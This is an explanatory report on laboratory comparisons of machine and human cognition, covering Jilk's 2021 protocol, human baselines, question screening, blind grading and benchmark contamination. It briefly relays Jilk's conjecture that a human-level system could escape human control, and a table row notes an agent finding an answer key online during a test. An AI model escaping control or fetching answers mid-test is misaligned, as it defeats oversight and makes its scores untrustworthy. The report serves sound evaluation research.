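# Comparing the cognition of machines and people in the laboratory

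## What a laboratory comparison measures

In a laboratory comparison of machine and human cognition, researchers give a computer system and a sample of people the same mental tasks and compare the results. The tasks can be sums, puzzles, games or questions about a short story. The method draws heavily on developmental and comparative psychology, whose researchers have long compared the minds of adults with those of infants or chimpanzees.

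Suppose that a system and 100 adults answer the same 20 questions. The adults get 16 right on average, and the system gets 16 right too. Someone reading that result might take it to support any of these claims:

- The system scores as well as the average adult on these 20 questions.
- The system is as good as the average adult at whatever general ability the questions test.
- The system solves the questions in the same way as people do.
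- The system understands the questions, or is conscious.

The experiment directly supports only the claim about scores. Each of the other claims needs its own kind of further evidence.

### The system and the people

In this report, the *subject system* is the non-human system under test, including any tools and software around its model. The term comes from Jilk (2021), in *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems*. Today the model is usually a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues and that writes its answers piece by piece from those predictions. The *prompt* is the input the experimenter gives the model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, quote a prompt from a grammar test. It contains two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied"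 and "Every child have studied", and an instruction to reply with the number of the better one.

An *agent* is a model with further software around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness passes the model's output to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. An experimenter therefore has to decide how much of this to count as the system being tested. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the model and harness together, because developers often keep the system's inner workings private and a score for the bare model would not represent how the system performs in use. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.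 Jilk argues that every test must use exactly the same system, with the same data and training, because otherwise developers could re-engineer it for each new challenge.

The *human baseline* is the measured performance of a described sample of people on the same tasks. In the example, it is the average of 16 out of 20, together with a description of who the 100 adults were and how they took the test. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format, access to tools and any worked examples.

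### From a score to an ability

A *task* is a piece of work with an input and a standard of success, such as multiplying 312 by 745. An *ability*, such as skill at arithmetic, lets someone do well across a range of tasks. Researchers can't observe an ability directly. They observe *performance*, which is what a person or system does on a particular test, and use it to try to infer *competence*, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure.

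Performance can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who cheats and scores well without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone notes that babies drop their favorite toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. Yet when experimenters show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. Firestone infers that babies expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands.

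A machine, like a student, can cheat on a test. Jilk describes a program that recognizes each test question and looks up the correct response in a database. It could answer all 20 questions on a test correctly and still be unable to answer a 21st that isn't in the database.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet during the test, the score reflects its ability to search rather than its memory, even though the questions are the same.

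Chance also limits what a short test can show. If the 20 questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, 16 right answers are compatible with a true success rate of about 58 to 92 percent (the 95 percent Wilson interval). The system's success rate on the whole pool could therefore be well below the average adult's or well above it.

Even the modest claim about scores depends on the answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, checked the keys of nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, by putting 30 items from each to 117 people. On average, the participants' answers agreed with the official key on only 69.7 percent of trials. In a task about telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was 45 percent, where guessing would give 50. People rated one remark in that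 task, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the key labels it unsupportive. A machine that matched this key perfectly would outscore people because it answered differently from them. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjects such as humor and moral judgment, where a single correct answer is hardest to defend, so the figure should not be applied to arithmetic.

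### Method and understanding

Equal totals can come from quite different answers. The system would still score 16 out of 20 if its four mistakes fell on questions that nearly every adult got right. Ying and colleagues therefore treat "human-level" and "human-like" as separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. A human-level system matches or exceeds people's accuracy. A human-like system makes similar errors to people, is unsure about similar things, and gives answers that vary as they would across a population of people.

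A machine and a person who give similar answers may have reached them by different methods. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe any information processor: the problem it solves, the steps and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil both add, so they match at the first level but differ at the other two. Ying and colleagues point out that most machine testing examines only the first level.

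Millière and Rathkopf argue that a difference in method does not count against a machine's ability, so long as the method is general. A network that has learned a general procedure for adding is competent even if no human adds that way, whereas a giant table of memorized sums is not, because it has no answer for a sum missing from the table. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the view that a machine must use human methods to be competent. Their position seems right for anyone who wants to know what a system can do, and Burnell and colleagues build their framework on the same basis, scoring what a system accomplishes rather than how. But the method is what matters to a psychologist who hopes to use the machine as a model of the human mind.

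Jilk states that good scores alone do not support any conclusion about understanding or consciousness. Firestone likewise separates the question of whether a machine processes information as people do from the question of whether it has a mind. A test score is evidence about understanding or consciousness only when combined with a philosophical premise about what understanding is.

### Why people, and which people

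Jilk uses people as the reference out of concern for safety. A system with all the major cognitive capabilities of a person could be copied, sped up and connected directly to other machines, and Jilk expects that humans would not control it for long. If a system had a blind spot that people lack, people could exploit it. The argument is a conjecture, and Jilk grants that a system quite unlike a human mind might also escape control, so a match with people is at best one warning sign among several.

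Human scores are also easy to interpret, because people have good intuitions about what other people can do. And anyone deciding whether to automate a job needs to know how the machine compares with the worker. Millière and Rathkopf add that humans are the only undisputed example of cognition that runs on language. They accept human abilities as a starting point for a search, but not as a requirement for other minds.

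*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" performance has no fixed reference point, because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. In the 20-question test, suppose each of the 100 adults has an 80 percent chance of getting any given question right, independently of the others. The typical adult will score 16, and the best will almost certainly score 19 or 20 through luck alone. If the adults act as a group and submit the most common answer to each question, they will get practically everything right. A system that scores 16 therefore matches the typical adult but does worse than both the best individual and the group. Real people vary in ability and tend to share mistakes, which would change these numbers, but whether the system counted as human-level would still depend on which human score it was compared with.

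Published definitions differ in this way. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one that sets the threshold for AI at the average human and reserves a separate label, AI+, for systems beyond the most intelligent human. Jilk compares the system with a single typical adult, whose expected score the experimenter estimates from a sample. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report what percentage of a sample the system outperforms. Their sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, which excludes a large part of humanity.

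Other comparisons measure machines against experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, specialists average about 70 percent, and Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, put the best models of the time at 85 to 88 percent. They also mention evaluations of agents in which the best systems reached only 50 to 70 percent of human performance. These findings are compatible because they come from different tasks and different people, but the phrase "human-level" hides both differences. Romero and colleagues would like to replace it with scales that express a task's difficulty as the share of the world's population expected to succeed at it.

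Some comparisons of machines with people don't test any people. Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other creatures against an inflated idea of human competence, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to critics who judge that machines fall short. The obvious way to correct this is to measure how well people actually perform.

### From Turing's game to full protocols

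In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a party game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Machine-learning researchers later relied on benchmarks instead. The best-known early one was ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs from 2009. In the years that followed, systems reached the reported human score on several major benchmarks within a year of their release. Claims of "human-level" and "superhuman" machines multiplied, as did reports of strange failures. Firestone's examples include an image classifier that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow, and programs that solved college mathematics but could fail to add seven ones.

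Researchers have proposed methods for making these comparisons. Firestone called in 2020 for "species-fair" tests, which allow for the different constraints on people and machines, and Jilk published a complete protocol in 2021. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) covers the human side of such studies. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a framework that divides cognition into ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and tests each with questions that developers have not seen. Practice has lagged behind these proposals, according to a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, cited by Romero and colleagues, which found small or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and human scores reported without any statement of uncertainty.

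Stronger systems have made the results harder to interpret. By late 2026, frontier models had contributed to machine-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. That November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The prompts came in families of four close variants, and under a stricter scoring rule, a model got credit for a family only if it succeeded consistently across the variants and across repeated attempts. Under that rule, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at just over 92 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored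 one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Across all the models, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

Two features of the exam qualify the result. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots and is a poor measure of how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The strict rule also lowers scores. Anyone who is right 98 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, gets four in a row right only about 92 percent of the time, and a tired human would lose points in the same way. Still, on questions this easy, the best models would have scored 19 or 20 on a 20-question test with one attempt each, and almost none of their unreliability would have shown.

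## Jilk's 2021 protocol, step by step

David Jilk is a former technology entrepreneur who, according to The Colorado Sun, has written papers on cognitive neuroscience and the dangers of AI. He wrote the protocol because none of the existing tests seemed adequate. Most measured a single ability or depended on a single theory of intelligence, so anyone who held a different theory could dismiss the result. The Winograd schema challenge of 2012, for example, tests whether a machine can work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Other researchers had proposed tests of creativity, game playing or consciousness.

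Some proposed tests take place outside the laboratory. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Jilk objects that tests of this sort need a robot and give no warning, because by the time a machine passes one, the event that people hoped to foresee has already happened.

A laboratory test could give warning, but once it is public, developers can write a program that solves only that test. Jilk calls this "test protocol engineering". In 2015 some researchers discussed a "Turing Olympics" of several tests, but developers could still engineer a solution to each test. To avoid this, Jilk set rules for writing the questions but left the questions themselves open.

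### The procedure

An experimenter who follows the protocol works through these steps:

1. State a claim about the subject system. Jilk's main example is that it "meets or exceeds human-level cognitive capabilities in both breadth and depth". A more modest claim would be that it falls short of people in some areas, but not catastrophically.
2. Test the system on disclosed questions, which its developers have had the chance to see. They come from earlier challenges, so the stock grows with use. Jilk calls this the "baseline" test, which is not the same thing as a human baseline. Easy questions are useful here, because they weed out systems that are clearly below human level.
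3. Inspect the system's mechanisms and training, and judge how well it would do on questions it has never met. A program that looks up stored answers would pass the previous step and fail this one.
4. Set a starting confidence in the claim. For a system that did well on the disclosed questions and seems built for generality, Jilk suggests 10 to 20 percent.
5. Present undisclosed questions, in sets written by different challengers. Anyone can be a challenger, but every question must be viable: most people answer it well, though not perfectly, and graders score it consistently.
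6. Give the answers to several graders without telling them which came from the system.
7. Compare the system's score with the average human score and adjust the confidence, sharply downward after a poor result or moderately upward after a good one. Then return to step 5 with another challenger's questions.

The inspection in step 3 is now the hardest step for an outsider to carry out, because developers keep so much private. An outsider can respond by setting a low starting confidence. Jilk allows a system to overcome a low start by doing well in later challenges, but the series of challenges must then be longer.

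Recent public contests partly resemble step 5. Burnell and colleagues launched one on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, alongside their framework, inviting the public to design tests of five cognitive abilities. In November 2026 Google DeepMind opened another to accompany Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that it offers $50,000 in prizes over three weeks for tasks that the best models still fail. A contestant with that incentive will look for any question that makes a model fail, however obscure. Jilk foresaw this problem, and the viability rule guards against it by requiring challengers to show that ordinary people can answer the question.

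Jilk also wants third parties to be able to test a system without showing its developers the questions. Jilk proposes doing this through an application program interface, which lets one program send requests to another. But requests to a commercial model usually go to the developer's own computers, so the questions stay secret only if the company neither reads them nor trains on them.

### Why the test looks the way it does

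Each question is a single page-sized image. People see it on a screen, and the system receives the image data or views the screen through a camera. Jilk chose images because a page can hold a diagram, a hand-drawn sketch or an ambiguous scene as well as words. In 2021 the leading language models accepted only text, so this requirement excluded them unless someone added software to interpret the page. Today's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can take the test without such software.

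The choice still makes sense. Burnell and colleagues suggest that direct text input is in one sense "easier" than reading from an image, because the system doesn't have to pick out letters and words. They think a generally intelligent system should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. Images also remain a weak point for machines, as the errors on Humanity's First Exam showed.

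The protocol's use of still pages has dated. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 published psychology experiments and measured how closely each model's average answers tracked people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean across models was 0.39 for text experiments, 0.29 for images and 0.14 for video. Low agreement with people doesn't necessarily mean poor performance, and the models may have struggled with the length of the video input rather than its content. Even so, a test that uses only still pages leaves out the format in which machines and people differed most.

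Answers are in text. Jilk concedes that this might make the test too easy, since it leaves out drawing and physical skill, but defends the choice because text is easy to collect and score. In 2021 the restriction mostly left out things that machines did badly. Many systems can now produce images, speak, or operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Burnell and colleagues include all of these except producing images in their list of abilities to test. Jilk leaves open the possibility of image answers, and a new version of the protocol would probably need them.

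Neither the people nor the system may consult online or printed materials. People get pencil and paper, and the system gets "the digital equivalent", which Jilk doesn't define. For a language model, this most naturally means space to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A tool that runs code is closer to a calculator, which the people in the room don't have. An agent that normally searches the web would have to work without searching. This conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' advice to test a system together with its built-in tools. Their approach is better for predicting how a system will perform at work, but Jilk's rule makes it easier to find out what the system can do with what it has already learned.

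For a careful test, Jilk recommends trying out the questions on one group of people, then giving the test to a fresh group alongside the system. The fresh group corrects for luck in choosing the questions. Suppose 70 percent of all adults can answer a certain question, and a challenger tries it on 20 people and keeps it if between 75 and 90 percent get it right. The question should fail, but it will pass about four times in ten by chance. If the challenger then used the first group's results as the human baseline, people would look better on that question than they are. A fresh group would bring the figure back toward 70 percent.

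The same graders mark both the system's answers and the people's. If the graders were different, a strict one marking the system and a lenient one marking the people could give different scores to equally good answers.

### Blind grading

Graders who know that an answer came from a machine might mark it down out of suspicion or up out of admiration, so the protocol hides the source of each answer from them. Unlike Turing's game, which a machine wins by passing for a person, Jilk's protocol gives no points for sounding human.

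Graders might still recognize the machine's answers. Jilk considers this unlikely, arguing that people in Turing-style tests often mistake quite simple programs for humans, and that a system with near-human cognition should easily imitate human style. But the system has no instruction to disguise itself, and a grader with a pile of short, hasty answers may well notice one that is perfectly spelled and three times as long. A length limit would remove some of the clues. Experimenters could also check the blinding by asking graders afterwards to guess which answers came from the machine.

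Recent studies have adopted parts of this procedure. *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of decision-making in laboratory work, used the same scoring guide for people and models on 100 questions and withheld the identity of the human participants from the graders. But the graders were AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even without names they might favor answers written in a style like their own.

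In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model took the legal-citation exams that five law reviews set for students who want to join their staff. Where blind grading proved impractical, the graders knew which paper was the model's but used the same scoring guide and points as for the students. A shared guide helps less than it seems to, because graders can still be biased wherever it leaves room for judgment. Citation exams leave little room for judgment, far less than an explanation of a character's motives would.

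Graders also need to work without seeing one another's marks. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of an AI agent as an examiner, a university instructor graded 35 handwritten exam papers with the names masked, and finished before looking at any of the agent's scores. Jilk asks for several human graders, but this study had only one, so it couldn't measure how much two instructors would have disagreed.

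### The same system throughout

Jilk requires the system to keep the same data and training throughout because a bright, motivated person could answer one set of viable questions after another without studying in between. A system with similar abilities should be able to do the same. If engineers repair the system after each failure, any improvement in its scores partly reflects their work.

The rule was easier to apply when a system was a single program. A company can now update a model without changing its name, and the software around the model can matter as much as the model itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organizers' standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A tester who froze only the model could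 switch setups between challenges and still claim to have kept its data and training the same. The rule therefore must also cover the harness, the tools and the settings.

Agents with a lasting memory raise a harder problem. An agent that saves notes during one challenge and reads them during the next is no longer quite the same system. The experimenter can restore its original state before each challenge, but then it can't learn from earlier challenges as a person would. Jilk doesn't discuss this case. Restoring the original state seems better for this protocol, because otherwise the order of the challenges would affect the scores.

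The protocol is also slow. Challengers need to write questions, try them on people and recruit graders, so the frozen system may be out of date by the end of several rounds. Confidence in that system doesn't automatically extend to its successor.

### One question from writing to score

One of Jilk's sample questions describes coming home to find the garage door open and asks for two possible reasons. It tests abductive reasoning, which means working back from a fact to a likely explanation. Jilk gives no scoring guide or results for it, but a challenger could proceed as follows.

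The challenger puts the question on a page, perhaps above a sketch of a house with an open, empty garage. The scoring guide awards 50 points for each plausible reason. Sixty adults try it and average 84 out of 100, so the question is neither too hard nor too easy.

Next, five graders with teaching experience mark the same sixty answers. Some give 100 to a man who wrote "a burglar" and "someone broke in", and others give him 50. The challenger adds a line saying that two descriptions of the same event count as one reason. When the graders mark the answers again, their scores differ by only a few points.

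Disagreements like this are common with open-ended questions. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people experienced in business-school grading often gave the same answer different partial credit. But each had written a separate scoring guide. Jilk's graders share one, so their scores should differ less.

In the test, sixty new adults and the subject system answer the question as part of a larger set, and the graders receive all the answers in random order. The system answers, "Someone in the household forgot to close it. A family member left it open." Under the new line in the guide, these two sentences count as one reason, so the graders give the answer 50. The new adults average 82.

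That is a poor answer, but many people will have lost the same 50 points. The experimenter averages the system's scores over the whole set before changing their confidence in the claim. If the challenger then publishes the question, it can't count as new again. The garage-door question already doesn't count as new, because it appeared in Jilk's paper.

### Objections and replies

Jilk anticipates a series of objections, some of which hold that the protocol tests too little.

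One objection is that the protocol leaves out learning, since the system can't train between challenges. Jilk replies that a system must already have learned a great deal to do well, and that a question can introduce something new and require the respondent to use it. The second point has held up, because language models can often pick up a rule from a few examples in the prompt. But the first treats having learned as proof of being able to learn. A model may have learned from a huge amount of text during training and still be unable to retain anything new afterwards. Burnell and colleagues list learning as a separate faculty and note that in many current systems it happens only during training or within a single prompt. Jilk admits that the protocol could miss long-term learning and learning from experience, and this gap remains.

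Jilk argues that most people are only modestly creative and that a machine wouldn't need to be an Einstein to be dangerous, so small tests of creativity are enough, such as writing two rhyming lines about the weather or naming a use for a pen other than writing. The argument suits a comparison with a typical person, but the examples are outdated because any leading chatbot can now produce a rhyming couplet on request. A harder test might require many different ideas. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure creativity itself objectively, but they do include the ability to generate a wide variety of ideas.

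The protocol also doesn't require a body. Jilk accepts this and says that a system able to move around the internet could be uncontrollable without one. Agents that operate computers have made that point more persuasive. They have also exposed a weakness in the protocol, since a typed answer to a still image doesn't show whether a system can carry out a long series of actions on a computer.

Jilk also suspected that a system would need a real or simulated body during training to learn about space and movement. The evidence is mixed. Models trained without bodies can answer many questions about physical objects. But Wu and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with people's by topic and found the least agreement on physical reasoning, where it averaged 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. Either the lack of a body or poor vision might explain this.

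Later work has weakened Jilk's reply about games more than the other replies. Some researchers had argued that playing games is the best test of intelligence. Jilk answers that their argument makes games sufficient for such a test, not necessary. Jilk adds that a page can show a position and ask for the next move, provided that most people know the game or can learn it from the page. But choosing a move from a printed position leaves out exploration, in which a player works out the rules by trying things and seeing what happens. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 environments that come with no instructions and that people can solve without training. A single page can't reproduce them. The protocol could include them, with little change to its other rules, if a challenge were allowed to respond to the player's actions.

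Another objection is that the protocol is too demanding, because it requires knowledge of human culture that has nothing to do with cognitive ability. Jilk replies that nobody can cleanly separate cultural knowledge from cognitive ability in people, and that a capable system could learn the culture by reading. To keep questions from depending on obscure knowledge, challengers draw their respondents from a broad population of adults who share a first language. A critic can contest a question by trying it on a broader population with the same language.

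Language models have confirmed the prediction about reading, so this objection is now much weaker. The worry now is the opposite, that a model that has read far more than any person may answer from memory a question that a person has to think through. Sharing a first language also doesn't make people typical of humanity. If all the respondents are American, the protocol compares the system with a typical American.

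### Has anyone run it?

Jilk mentions reducing the protocol to practice in the abstract, but the paper reports no trial. Searches of the web and preprint archives in December 2026, by title, author and method, found no full run by anyone else and no study that used the protocol. The searches weren't exhaustive, and a company could have run the protocol privately.

*CogGym* is the most closely related work found. Wu and colleagues write each experiment once in a standard format, and software turns that file into a web page for people and a prompt for a model, so both get closely matching instructions, materials and answer options. Converting an experiment takes about an hour, with an AI agent writing the first draft and a researcher checking it against the original. The team also recruited 521 new participants to repeat 15 of the experiments.

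The two projects differ in other respects. *CogGym* uses published experiments, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the source paper for 29 of 175 from the materials alone, although recognizing a paper was not associated with closer agreement with people. Many of the experiments ask for judgments that have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so Wu and colleagues measure agreement with human answers instead of using graders. *CogGym* also has no succession of challengers and no running estimate of confidence in a claim.

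The missing parts are probably the expensive ones. A full run needs a steady supply of new questions, two groups of people for each set, and a panel of graders who remain available while the system is kept unchanged. A developer has little reason to pay for this when a cheaper benchmark will produce a score in an afternoon.

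## Choosing the test questions

The choice of questions can determine whether machines or people score higher. Jilk's viability test specifies numerically how hard a question can be and how much graders can disagree about the answers.

### The limits on a question

A challenger first tries the question on a representative sample of people, whose answers earn between 0 and 100 points. Jilk proposes an average between 75 and 90 percent for an open question, and a moderately higher one for a multiple-choice question, where people can guess. If 75 percent of people know the answer to a four-option question and the rest guess at random, about 81 percent will get it right. Jilk expects that experience may shift this range, but says the average must never fall below 50 percent or, in any sample of reasonable size, reach 100 percent.

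The lower limits keep out ambiguous questions and obscure ones that a prize-seeking challenger might look for. If obscure questions counted, developers would have to train their systems on large amounts of specialist material that has little to do with general ability. The upper limits keep out questions so easy that a trivial program could answer them, since success on those would raise confidence in a system unjustifiably.

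Several graders then mark the same human answers. Jilk suggests that the marks agree closely enough if their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a mark from the average, is about 5 points. A wider spread suggests that the marks depend on the graders' tastes or cultural background. It also makes the question's difficulty uncertain, because the average human score then depends on who is grading.

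The 50 percent floor also excludes some questions with faulty answer keys. It would exclude the task about supportive remarks that Ying and colleagues examined, where most answers differed from the key. But it would also exclude a puzzle with a correct key if most people chose a tempting wrong answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a more selective check, which uses methods from psychological testing to flag questions with odd answer patterns for experts to review. For instance, if the best respondents miss a question more often than the worst, the key may be wrong.

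The limits exclude expert ability altogether. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, includes one about how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Few ordinary adults could answer it. Jilk leaves out such questions on purpose, but this gives the test a low ceiling. If people average 85 percent, a system with a perfect score leads by only 15 points, whether it is a little better than most adults or better than every expert.

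The upper limit also has a drawback, because many of the simple visual questions on which leading models still make mistakes, such as those in Humanity's First Exam, might not count as viable if people find them too easy. Burnell and colleagues want a wider range that includes tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, and tasks that test the limits of human ability. That seems better for current systems, whose strengths and weaknesses both lie largely outside Jilk's range. ARC-AGI-3 also screens its games on people before including them.

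### Luck in the screening

A small screening sample will let through many questions that should fail. If the earlier question, which 70 percent of adults can answer, is tried on 20 adults, the most likely result is 14 correct answers, which is too few. But the chance of 15 correct answers is 17.9 percent, of 16 is 13.0 percent, of 17 is 7.2 percent and of 18 is 2.8 percent. All four results are within the range from 75 to 90 percent, so the question has about a 41 percent chance of being admitted.

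If the challenger writes 100 questions of this kind, about 41 will pass the screening. The people in the screening samples will average about 79 percent on those 41, because the challenger kept the questions on which they happened to do well. If the subject system then answers 75 percent of the 41 correctly, it will seem to be 4 points behind people when it is really 5 points ahead.

The second human sample that Jilk recommends would return the baseline to about 70 percent, but the 41 unsuitable questions would still be in the test. If a challenger then dropped the questions on which the second sample did badly, the original problem would recur and the challenger would need a third sample.

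Larger screening samples help more. The same question would pass about 16 percent of the time with 100 people and about 2 percent of the time with 400. Small samples also lead to good questions being rejected. A question that 80 percent of adults can answer will fail a 20-person screening about a quarter of the time.

### Selection that favors people

Even with perfect screening, the viability test keeps questions that suit people. Suppose that on half of a bank of 200 questions, people average 80 percent and the machine 50, while on the other half people average 40 and the machine 70. Over the whole bank, they tie at 60. The viability test removes the second half, so people now lead by 30 points. A fresh human sample would show the same lead, because it isn't due to chance.

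Whether this is unfair depends on the claim being tested. Someone who says that a system has all the abilities of a typical person has little reason to object to questions that typical people answer well. But the 30-point lead doesn't show that people are better at the kind of task the bank was drawn from.

Challengers can also exaggerate the human advantage by keeping questions because current machines fail them. Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* had to try each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to expert review. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions. At the exam's release in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent, and the paper acknowledges that low scores were "partially by design". Chance also affects which questions stay, because a model that gets a question right half the time has an even chance of failing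 on the one attempt that counts.

Filtering can improve a test by removing questions that machines answer with a shortcut. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied an automatic filter to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Machine accuracy fell from 92 to 62 percent, while human performance stayed high. The 62 percent may be closer to the machines' real ability if the filter mostly removed questions with giveaway wording. But a filter that removed whatever questions machines were good at would produce a similar drop.

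The model used to filter the questions can also change how the tested models rank, as *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports. And questions written to be hard for machines can turn out to be harder for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) found that machines did better than people on Bamboogle, a set of general-knowledge questions written for this purpose.

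*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that collecting questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Experimenters who do it anyway can at least report results on those questions separately from results on the others. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, does this for its 437 questions filtered against the model GPT-3 and its 380 unfiltered ones.

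### Selection that favors machines

Questions taken from familiar material can give a model an advantage. Jilk's suggestions include multiplication tables, Winograd schemas and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. A person may be seeing a matrix puzzle for the first time, while a model may have trained on many similar puzzles and explanations of how to solve them.

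Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (*Cognitive Dark Matter*, 2026) argue that AI has progressed most where training data and tests are plentiful. They collected the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used when launching three models in late 2025. Most tested skills such as planning and logical reasoning, and few required social reasoning or the flexibility to drop a failing strategy. Part of that gap comes from their method, because the scheme they used already classed those two abilities as rarely explored in AI. Still, a comparison built from the benchmarks that AI laboratories favor would probably overstate the machine's abilities relative to people's.

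### Engineering for the test and contamination

Developers can engineer a system for a particular test, as Jilk feared, without a leak or any intent to cheat. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that when many teams try to improve on the same benchmark, the techniques that suit it survive.

Researchers can look for such engineering by comparing a system's results on popular benchmarks with its results on tests that developers had less reason to target. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made this kind of comparison across many models and found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimizing for particular benchmarks or reporting scores selectively. The method couldn't measure the effect directly, so it might have missed a modest amount of engineering.

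Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this happens: developers' software copies the test from the web, the software collects blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the test, similar questions enter the sets of examples used in later training, or someone deliberately includes the test to get a higher score. In experiments reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), training a model on test questions raised its average score by about 9 points. Ten detection methods became less reliable after further training.

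The most direct way to check whether a model has already seen the questions is to search its training data, but most developers of leading models don't publish those data. Outsiders have to look for signs in the model's behavior instead. CogGym, for example, asked a model to name the paper behind each experiment.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious sign that a model has memorized a text. The model predicts the next piece of the text, first on its own and then after seeing similar texts from the same collection. The similar texts usually help if the text is new to the model, but tend to make its predictions worse if it has memorized the text. When a small model was tested on a patent it had seen in training, the similar texts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. With an unseen patent, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

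Across 11 models with known training data, the method gave the expected ranking for about 95 percent of pairs of one seen and one unseen collection. It was much less reliable for single documents, at about 74 percent in a test on seven models, so it can't settle whether a particular question has leaked. The unseen collections were also newer than the seen ones, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Lau and colleagues call their results for commercial models exploratory. When any such method finds no contamination, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a finding about the method and the access available, rather than as proof that the training data is clean.

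### What private questions, new questions and audits can prevent

A held-out question is one that the developers have never seen and that has never been in the training data. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five ways a system can gain an unfair advantage, and argue that keeping questions private blocks only the direct one.

| Route | What the system gets | Example | Main safeguard |
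|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, even if reworded or translated | A published test turns up in training data | Keep the question private |
| Derivative | The material behind the question | A private medical question relies on a published case report | Require facts from several sources |
| Temporal | The outcome the question asks about | A system "predicts" a discovery it has read about | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ended |
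| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | A new word problem follows a familiar template | Compare scores on altered versions |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the answer key online | Cut off the internet and review the agent's actions |

Test questions are also hard to keep private. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy new benchmarks into forums and other datasets, and warns that even tests with restricted access can reach training data indirectly.

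Writing new questions avoids those that have already leaked into a model's training data, but a new question can still follow an old template. A Winograd schema that replaces the well-known trophy and suitcase with a piano and a van is new only in its wording. A situation with no standard puzzle attached to it is a better starting point, though nobody outside the company that trained the model can be sure what the training data contain.

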